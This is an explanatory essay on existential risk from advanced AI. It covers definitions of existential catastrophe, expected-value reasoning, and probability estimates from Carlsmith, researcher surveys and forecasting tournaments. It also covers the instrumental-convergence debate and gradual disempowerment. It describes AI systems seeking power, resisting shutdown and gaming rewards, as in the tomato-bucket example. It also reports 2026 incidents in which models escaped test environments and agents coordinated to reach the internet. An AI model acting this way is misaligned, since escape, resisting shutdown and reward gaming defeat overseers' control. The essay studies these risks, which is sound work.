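# How existential risk analysis informs ethics and policy on advanced AI

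## What existential risk means and how its analysis leads to a decision

An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. Philosophers study such risks to work out what people alive now owe to the generations that might follow them. The risks also matter to governments and companies, which must decide how much to spend on prevention and whether and how fast to develop a dangerous technology. In recent years the subject has centred on advanced AI, which matches or exceeds humans at most tasks, and especially on superintelligence, which far exceeds them.

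### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while a genocide is local and terminal. He called risks existential only if they are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the definition to require that the extinction be premature or the lost potential be for *desirable* development. The philosopher Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks more briefly as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

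The definition includes the word "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest when the universe runs out of usable energy. The word "desirable" matters more, because it makes the definition depend on a value judgement. Two people can agree on every fact about a future in which unconscious machines have replaced conscious humans and still disagree about whether a catastrophe has occurred.

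Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an example of extinction by AI from Bostrom's early paper, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to solve it. For collapse, *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never returns. Such a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, and Bostrom thinks survivors would probably rebuild. Anyone who fears a permanent collapse therefore has to explain what would stop them. One possible explanation is that earlier generations have already used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easy to reach.

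A permanently bad regime can count as an existential catastrophe even if it kills nobody. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian government that uses advanced technology to take and keep control of the whole world, so that most people who live afterwards live badly. Bostrom had already sketched how AI might lead to such a regime, through a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. Researchers call this lock-in, meaning that values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent.

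A catastrophe from which humanity recovers falls outside the definition, however terrible it is. Bostrom's examples are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so pushed mass historical violence into a lesser class. Bostrom did say that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such a Reich could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. The classification depends only on whether the damage to humanity as a whole is permanent. An official who ranked risks by it alone would give no credit for preventing a war that would kill fifty million people, which is a reason not to use it that way.

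Greaves also points out that shortly after a world dictatorship took power, no one could be certain that it would be permanent. Defining an existential catastrophe as whatever *in fact* causes an enormous loss has stranger results too. Helping someone across a road changes, through a chain of small effects, which people are later conceived. If one of those people founds a permanent dictatorship a century later, the help arguably counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore leans towards a definition based on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, without claiming that the argument for it is conclusive. On this definition, an event is roughly an existential catastrophe if, on the evidence, it lowers the expected value of the future by about as much as premature extinction would. How large the loss must be remains vague, and *Clarifying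 existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as an open question about both Bostrom's definition and Ord's.

### From a risk to a decision

To decide what should be done, an analyst needs five things beyond these definitions: a probability, a value for what would be lost, a weight for each group of people affected, a rule for choosing, and a policy that somebody can carry out.

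Take an invented case. A safety measure would cut the risk that AI kills everyone in the next ten years from 2% to 1%. It would also slow medical research and use up money, at a cost of 20 million lives that people would otherwise have saved. About 8 billion people are alive. Without the measure the expected number of deaths from AI is 0.02 × 8 billion, or 160 million. With it the number is 80 million, plus the 20 million that the measure costs. By expected value the measure wins, 100 million deaths against 160 million. (An expected number is not a forecast. AI will kill everyone in this example or it will kill no one.)

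Someone who instead thinks that the measure would cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% should reject it, because the benefit of 8 million expected lives is less than the cost. Bostrom treats such a probability as the degree of belief that a reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. By this standard, a cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there, even if it turns out to be empty. The benefit depends on how much the measure reduces the risk, so a high risk does not by itself justify a measure that barely reduces it.

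Estimates of risk also cover different stretches of time, which makes them hard to compare. Converting them to hazard rates helps. A hazard rate is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given period, such as a year, if it has not happened before. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance of getting through *n* periods is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so a 2% risk over ten years corresponds to about 0.2% a year.

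The value at stake can change the result much more. The sum so far counts only the people whom the catastrophe would kill, but extinction also means that nobody lives afterwards. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which gives 10¹⁶ future lives. One percentage point of risk is then worth a hundred trillion lives, far more than the 20 million on the other side. This assumes, though, that if humanity survives AI, it will also survive everything else for a billion years. If other dangers instead impose a hazard rate of 10% per century, humanity lasts ten more centuries on average, which gives about ten billion lives at the same population. The same percentage point is then worth 100 million lives, a millionth of the earlier figure.

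The weight determines whether those future lives count in the sum at all. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. Someone who is never born because humanity died out has lost nothing, so the benefit of the measure stays near 80 million lives. On the impersonal view, possible people count too, including those whose existence depends on the choice. Intermediate positions give possible people less weight, but with Bostrom's figures the future can still dominate. If each possible future person counts for only a millionth as much as a living one, the future still adds 100 million to the benefit, more than the 80 million from the present generation. To stop the future from dominating, a person has to set its weight very close to zero or doubt the estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives.

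The choice of weight can even affect what counts as an existential disaster. Bostrom observed that if a desirable future must include the people alive today, then a smooth transition to a highly advanced civilisation eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would have died before it came. He called this a profound problem and left it unresolved.

Even with the original numbers, and counting only living people, the choice depends on the decision rule. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst case is extinction with or without the measure, so under maximin halving its probability doesn't count in the measure's favour. A follower of maximin would reject the measure and save the 20 million lives that would be lost under it. Bostrom rejects maximin for this sort of reason, since it implies that everyone should "start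 partying as if there were no tomorrow". His own rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. It favours the measure whether 20 million or 200 million lives would be lost, so long as those losses do not themselves add to existential risk. A regulator that required developers to stop or make the activity safer whenever the risk exceeded 0.5% would accept neither the original 2% risk nor the reduced 1%.

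The last step is to estimate how much the policy itself would reduce the risk. If only some countries adopt the measure and developers elsewhere carry on, the risk might fall only to 1.8%. That would save 16 million expected lives, fewer than would be lost because of the measure, assuming that loss stays the same. The estimate of probability should therefore include political feasibility, and an analyst who adds it at the end will tend to overrate measures that look good in theory.

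### Why AI became the main case

During the Cold War people discussed the end of humanity as a possible result of nuclear war, and as Ord recalls in *The Precipice*, the discussion faded when the Cold War ended. Bostrom revived it in 2002, focusing on technologies that did not yet exist. In his rough ranking of routes to sudden extinction, badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. He also listed superintelligence among the routes to a permanently bad future. In 2013 he argued that new technology is a general cause for worry because humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with its own inventions. By 2020 Ord was naming advanced AI and biotechnology as emerging risks that might be much greater than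 nuclear war or climate change. He put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at a very rough one in six, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported.

After that the warnings came increasingly from people who build AI. In May 2023 AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026 AI models escaped from poorly sealed test environments and compromised outside systems, and on 13 October about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee containment, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both, did not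 sign and has argued that such incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. He has a point, since a broken test environment is direct evidence about containment but only indirect evidence about extinction. In September Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. In November he spoke of something like a coin flip if laboratories build as fast as they can, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reported. The same article gives Hinton's December 2024 estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years. Spread evenly, Christiano's 15% is a hazard rate of about 5% a year and Hinton's range is 0.4 to 0.7% a year, though loss of control need not mean extinction and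 both estimates are subjective. When the AI company Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October, it mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the mention brief and thought the company was playing the danger down. By early December Anthropic had announced a delay in training its next frontier model, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Members of Congress had also put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares.

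### The main frameworks

Longtermists, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority, usually give possible future people a large weight and conclude that preventing existential catastrophe deserves far more effort than it gets. Others accept that weight but model background risk, the risk that remains in each period whatever anyone does about AI, and find that surviving this century is astronomically valuable only if later centuries are far safer. Some philosophers focus more on how good the future would be if humanity survives, and so on preventing the lock-in of bad values or institutions. Cost-benefit analysts can leave out future generations and estimate how much a government should spend on prevention by valuing the lives of people alive today at the value of a statistical life, about $10 million each in the United States. Economists who model growth and timing treat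 AI as a source of wealth and longer lives as well as of danger, and calculate how much risk is worth accepting or how long to wait. Decision theorists examine whether expected value is still a sound guide when the probabilities are tiny or unknown. Regulators and AI developers can avoid putting a figure on the future's value by setting a risk or capability threshold and requiring a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

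## Estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI

Nearly all of these frameworks need an estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. No one can calculate it from past cases, because there are none. Researchers have instead estimated it by breaking the risk into steps, surveying people who work on AI, and running forecasting contests. Published estimates range from almost zero to 99%, and some critics think that governments should not rely on any of them.

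### Breaking the risk into steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070 by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith worries that because power helps with almost any objective, a capable system with a flawed objective would have a reason to gain power and resist anyone trying to stop it. He split the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The last two columns below show how the overall probability changes if the probability of one step moves by ten percentage points and the others stay the same.

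| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
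| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%. Changing any one of them by ten points has little effect on the total, but if all six move together, it rises to 12.7% or falls to 1.6%, nearly an eightfold range. The errors are probably correlated, since someone who overrates engineers' ability to control AI will be too optimistic about several steps at once. When Carlsmith used low and then high estimates for every step, he got totals of about 1% and 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

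Dividing the argument into more steps also tends to lower the estimate, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Carlsmith checked for this with a three-step version (65% × 35% × 20%) and again got about 5%, though he acknowledged that he was by then used to thinking in six steps. Other analysts divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

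The 5% estimate may also be too low, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps failed. For instance, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that obeys them. In a May 2022 note, he raised his estimate to more than 10% but didn't give new probabilities for the individual steps. Treating the first two steps as certain would alone raise the original estimate to 9.9%.

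### Asking AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Different random groups answered three versions of a question about human extinction. In the general version, 1,321 people estimated the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The version that added "within the next 100 years" had the same median and a mean of 14.4%. The third version, which asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

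These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could disempower humanity and so cannot be more likely than all of them combined. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce such a gap between the means less than once in a hundred surveys. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of researchers give very high numbers. The choice between them matters in expected value calculations because the mean gives every respondent's estimate equal weight, while the median does not reflect how high the high estimates are.

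AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran it again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. On the general question, the median doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The doubling overstates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the mean rose by only two points. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

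Critics have attacked both the survey and the concerns behind it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses it alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI. The movement's critics say this focus distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method on the grounds that everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, and that all four wordings of the question gave similar results.

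That is a fair answer to the suspicion that one odd question produced the result, but it does not address the people who never replied. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely as everyone else to answer the later survey, their true share would be about a third instead of half. AI Impacts also thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in these venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they came out.

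*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question. The median answer was 10%, and the answers varied far less than the researchers' did. Because the models are trained on much the same human writing, their agreement is weak evidence about the risk.

### Asking forecasters

Expertise in AI does not make someone good at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought experts together with superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) reported that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction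 from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction as "near 3 per cent", which is the experts' figure and about eight times the superforecasters'.

A gap that large can determine whether a policy is worth adopting. If the hypothetical safety measure from the previous section, which would cause 20 million deaths, halved the risk, it would save about 15 million expected lives on the superforecasters' estimate and 120 million on the experts'. It is therefore worth adopting only on the experts' estimate.

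The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 8.6% from the experts, and AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so readers can't tell from the superforecasters' record which group to trust about 2100.

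Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between versions of the question. People who first saw example odds for rare events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers may be less affected by such differences, but nobody has shown that they are unaffected.

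Other estimates match or exceed the tournament experts' 3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the prediction platform Metaculus gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a mean probability of 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. AI contributed about ten percentage points to Ord's total of one in six for the century.

### Why the estimates disagree

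Some of the disagreement between estimates arises because they answer different questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, a financial threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded at about $160 billion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an AI able to wreck the world's institutions would still need another way to kill every survivor. It adds that a probability is of little use without its time span and assumptions.

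Individual researchers' estimates often lack a date or depend on a condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agrees with Williams, but thinks such action is 50% likely and would cut the risk to 10%, should give an overall estimate of 40%.

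Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a reworded form of Grace's general question at Harvard, and the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range. People who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are likely to be more worried than most. The organisers also added the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked the question more than two years after Grace's survey.

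Experts still disagree considerably about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their familiarity with safety concepts, their objections and their reactions to arguments for concern. They fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent that may escape control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same things useful, such as power and survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts.

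Field's result could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or equally that worried people seek out the arguments. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, came closer to testing them. Its 22 participants, forecasters and experts with opposed views, spent weeks considering each other's reasoning. Afterwards, the concerned group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer, and expected one of the most promising to narrow the gap by about one percentage point. The study had too few participants to support strong conclusions about experts in general, but it is evidence against the idea that ignorance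 explains most of the disagreement.

### Would AI seek that much power?

Instrumental convergence, which few of Field's experts had heard of, supports the third and fourth steps of Carlsmith's argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its defenders have shown much less than the argument needs. They have good reason to say that power would help agents achieve many different goals, but it does not follow that those agents would pursue power, let alone pursue it until humanity was permanently disempowered. Thorstad gives the example that he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

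One common argument for the stronger claim begins with training errors. Developers reward an AI system for a proxy for what they want, and the system learns the wrong behaviour. For example, one agent that lost points for every dry tomato it could see put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue but points out that they vary in severity. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if systems care far too little about whether they disempower humanity, and he doubts this is likely in AI that understands human morality as well as language models do. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why.

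Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to support the claim mathematically. They described an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and considered every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. Under at least half of the shuffles that make a difference, the agent does better by moving to where it has more options. Shutdown leaves it with none, so under most of these shuffles it does better to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that we can learn little from counting shuffles about what a trained agent will care about. He uses himself as an example: he could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. Most shuffles of his values would favour one of the crimes, but that doesn't make him likely to commit it. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large "Dreamland" of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. By the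 same theorem, most agents would then prefer Dreamland to the real world, and the danger would be easy to avoid.

These are good objections to the proofs, but they weaken Carlsmith's estimate less than they might seem to. Thorstad disputes a claim about a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth step has to hold for only some of the systems that people deploy. A model can also explain why an act is wrong and do it anyway, and Thorstad notes that a system planning to disempower people would have reason to hide its plan. He adds that many known examples of AI learning the wrong goal come from very simple systems. The escapes from test environments in 2026 make this less reassuring, though they are only indirect evidence about disempowerment. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, hundreds of agents coordinated to reach the open internet,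 according to a *Bloomberg* report on insider.gr.

A premise can be true even if the argument for it is weak. If Thorstad persuades someone to cut the probability of Carlsmith's third step from 40% to 10%, their overall estimate falls to 1.3%, which is still above the 1% benchmark in the economist Charles Jones's model of how much to spend on prevention.

### Should policy rely on the numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject attempts to estimate this risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. For advanced AI, there is neither a set of similar past events nor an accepted theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published figures as guesses that look more precise than they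 are.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's good record makes their estimates of existential risk more credible. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of a hundred unrelated disasters. If the forecasts are right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens. If the true risk is ten times smaller, that chance is 90%. Seeing no disasters is therefore unsurprising either way, and most forecasters never make a hundred such forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

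Some people who offer estimates acknowledge how uncertain they are. In September 2026, Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Carlsmith says that his own numbers should be "held very lightly", but he prefers them to phrases such as "significant risk" because two people can agree that a risk is significant while one means 1% and the other 40%. Policy also depends on assumptions about the risk, even when nobody estimates it. A government that leaves AI developers alone, for example, is acting as if the risk were low or regulation useless.

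Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend acting, and they favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Mengesha (2026) argues similarly in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that when people cannot agree on a forecast, policies that depend on it end in gridlock or fail when the future turns out differently. He proposes testing each policy against hundreds of possible futures, which is one of several ways to act without settled probabilities.

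The remaining dispute is about restrictions with serious downsides, which are worth having only if the risk is high enough. Estimates of the risk are too rough to distinguish 3% from 6%, but an official can instead work out how much a restriction would have to reduce it. The measure that would cause 20 million deaths is worth adopting if it lowers the risk to the 8 billion people alive by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Judging whether it does is hard, but easier than estimating the exact risk. Even then, the risk estimate alone doesn't determine the right policy. In AI Impacts' later survey, half the respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but 34% would have felt most optimistic with faster AI progress and 34% with slower progress, as Portfolio reports.

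### Catastrophe without a single event

Carlsmith's steps describe a recognisable disaster in which AI systems seize power and people fail to stop them. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two types of AI existential risk*, calls this risk decisive because one overwhelming event, or a short series of them, causes the catastrophe. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock. In her example, AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights build up over years and make one another worse. People who no longer trust the news find it harder to agree on a response to a cyberattack, and a government that has lost tax revenue can do less to repair the damage.

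A hypothetical example shows how estimates can miss a collapse that AI makes possible but does not trigger. Suppose that every year there is a 2% chance of a severe global shock unrelated to AI, such as a war or a financial collapse. For the first twenty years, society would recover from such a shock. After that, the accumulated harms from AI are so great that a shock in any of the next ten years would cause a permanent collapse. The chance of collapse over the thirty years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, all of it in the last ten. Carlsmith's method would put the risk at zero, because no AI system in the example seeks power. A survey respondent might also put it at zero, because the war or financial collapse would look like the cause. A constant yearly hazard rate would not fit either, because the danger in year 25 depends on the damage done in earlier years.

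*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how a catastrophe could happen slowly, without any sudden shock. States serve people partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI does people's work more cheaply, organisations that rely on it will outcompete those that keep people in charge, and governments will have less reason to listen to citizens who contribute little. Each step might be legal and even popular. A company enriched by automation can lobby for rules that suit it, and those rules speed up automation elsewhere. Even if no AI system ever disobeyed an order, people might eventually have too little influence over the economy or the state to reverse the process.

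Voters and owners might avert the danger by telling obedient AI systems to protect human interests, and AI advisers could help them see it coming. But voters and owners would have to agree and act before they lost their influence, while countries and companies that held back risked falling behind. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely this is to succeed.

Rosenberg's study suggests that the choice of question matters a lot here. The researchers also asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a large decline in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics, who had given 0.12% to an existential catastrophe by 2100, put this chance at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The longer period and the milder outcomes both raise these figures, so they are not estimates of gradual disempowerment. But the two groups were much closer on slow and varied harm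 than on catastrophe this century. Because gradual disempowerment has no obvious starting date to forecast, Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring it directly, for example by tracking how much of the economy runs on AI instead of human labour.

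## The argument that survival comes first

How hard a government should work to prevent a catastrophe depends on both how likely it is and how much would be lost. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

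If only deaths mattered, most people would be right. With today's population of about 8 billion, the war that kills 99% would kill 7.92 billion people, and extinction would kill another 80 million. But extinction would also end human history. Parfit pointed out that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. His comparison of the two wars assumes that the survivors eventually rebuild. If they never could, killing 99% would itself be an existential catastrophe, and the gap between the wars would be much smaller.

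Parfit's guess about most people seems correct. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which researchers gave 1,251 members of the British public versions of his comparison, with 80% of people killed instead of 99%. In the group that saw the basic version, most ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater difference. The study measured people's first impressions, not whether those impressions are right.

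Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of happiness, and extinction would prevent nearly all of it. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the highest achievements in science, the arts and the struggle for a just world, the greatest of which probably lie in future centuries. This second reason does not depend on how many people will live, so it would still hold if the enormous population figures in later versions of the argument were wrong.

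### Bostrom's argument and maxipok

In 2013 Bostrom used Parfit's comparison in an argument that reducing existential risk should take priority over almost everything else. It has five premises:

1. The future could contain a vast number of good lives.
2. It would be a great loss if those lives never happened.
3. An existential catastrophe would permanently prevent them, or make them far worse.
4. People alive now can make such a catastrophe less likely.
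5. People should choose between actions by expected value.

His lowest estimate is the 10¹⁶ lives used earlier, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth. If humanity settles other parts of the universe, his estimate rises to at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If future minds run mainly on computers, it rises to 10⁵⁴ years, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

The premise about loss depends on how one values a life. Bostrom assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when someone lives it or whether that person already exists. He presents this view as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and does not try to refute the others.

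Human extinction might not be a permanent loss if another intelligent species evolved on Earth. Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, especially if the catastrophe also killed the great apes and our other close relatives. Even if a new species appeared, it might lack the qualities that make human life valuable.

The expected value of a small reduction in risk is then easy to calculate. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸. Multiplied by 10¹⁶ lives, it gives 10⁸, so this minute reduction is worth 100 million lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people. The larger estimates give stranger results. If the figure of 10⁵² lives has only a 1% chance of being right, it still contributes 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom puts this at 10²⁰, apparently through a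 slip in the arithmetic, but his point does not depend on it.)

Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, follows from these premises. Let *q* be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe and *V* the average value of the future if it does. If the future after a catastrophe is worth almost nothing by comparison, the expected value of the future is about *qV*. Raising *q* by a small amount Δ*q* then adds Δ*q* × *V*, while an ordinary good deed adds some benefit *b* without changing *q*. If *V* is 10¹⁶ lives, a benefit of 20 million lives is worth the same as an increase in *q* of one in 500 million. When two options differ in *q* by more than that, the one with the higher *q* nearly always has the higher expected value, so an altruist can rank them by *q* alone.

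The derivation works only if *V* is about the same whichever option people choose. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb rather than an absolute principle, because there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He also limits it to actions motivated by impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, so it is advice about where unselfish effort will do the most good.

Even so, the rule changes how one would judge ordinary good deeds. Bostrom argues that if someone saved a billion lives, the effect on existential risk would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a billion lives are one ten-millionth of the total. If saving them raised existential risk by more than one in ten million, perhaps by worsening a conflict over resources, the rescue would have negative expected value. Hardly anyone could estimate such an effect, or even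 tell whether the rescue would raise or lower the risk. An aid agency that took this reasoning literally would not know whether to save the billion people, so the rule is much more useful for choosing between projects meant to reduce existential risk than for judging everything else.

### Why safety outweighs speed

The same enormous future might seem to be a reason to hurry. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays spreading through space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time. If each life lasts a century, or roughly three billion seconds, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second. On these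 figures, bringing advanced technology forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could delay the settlement of space by only years or decades. He calculated that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. To see why, suppose that a future in space would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, and so does an extra percentage point of risk. If the future would last several billion years, the acceptable delay is several times longer. (An entry called *Astronomical waste* on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that writers often use the phrase for the loss of the whole future through extinction. Bostrom used it for the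 cost of delay.)

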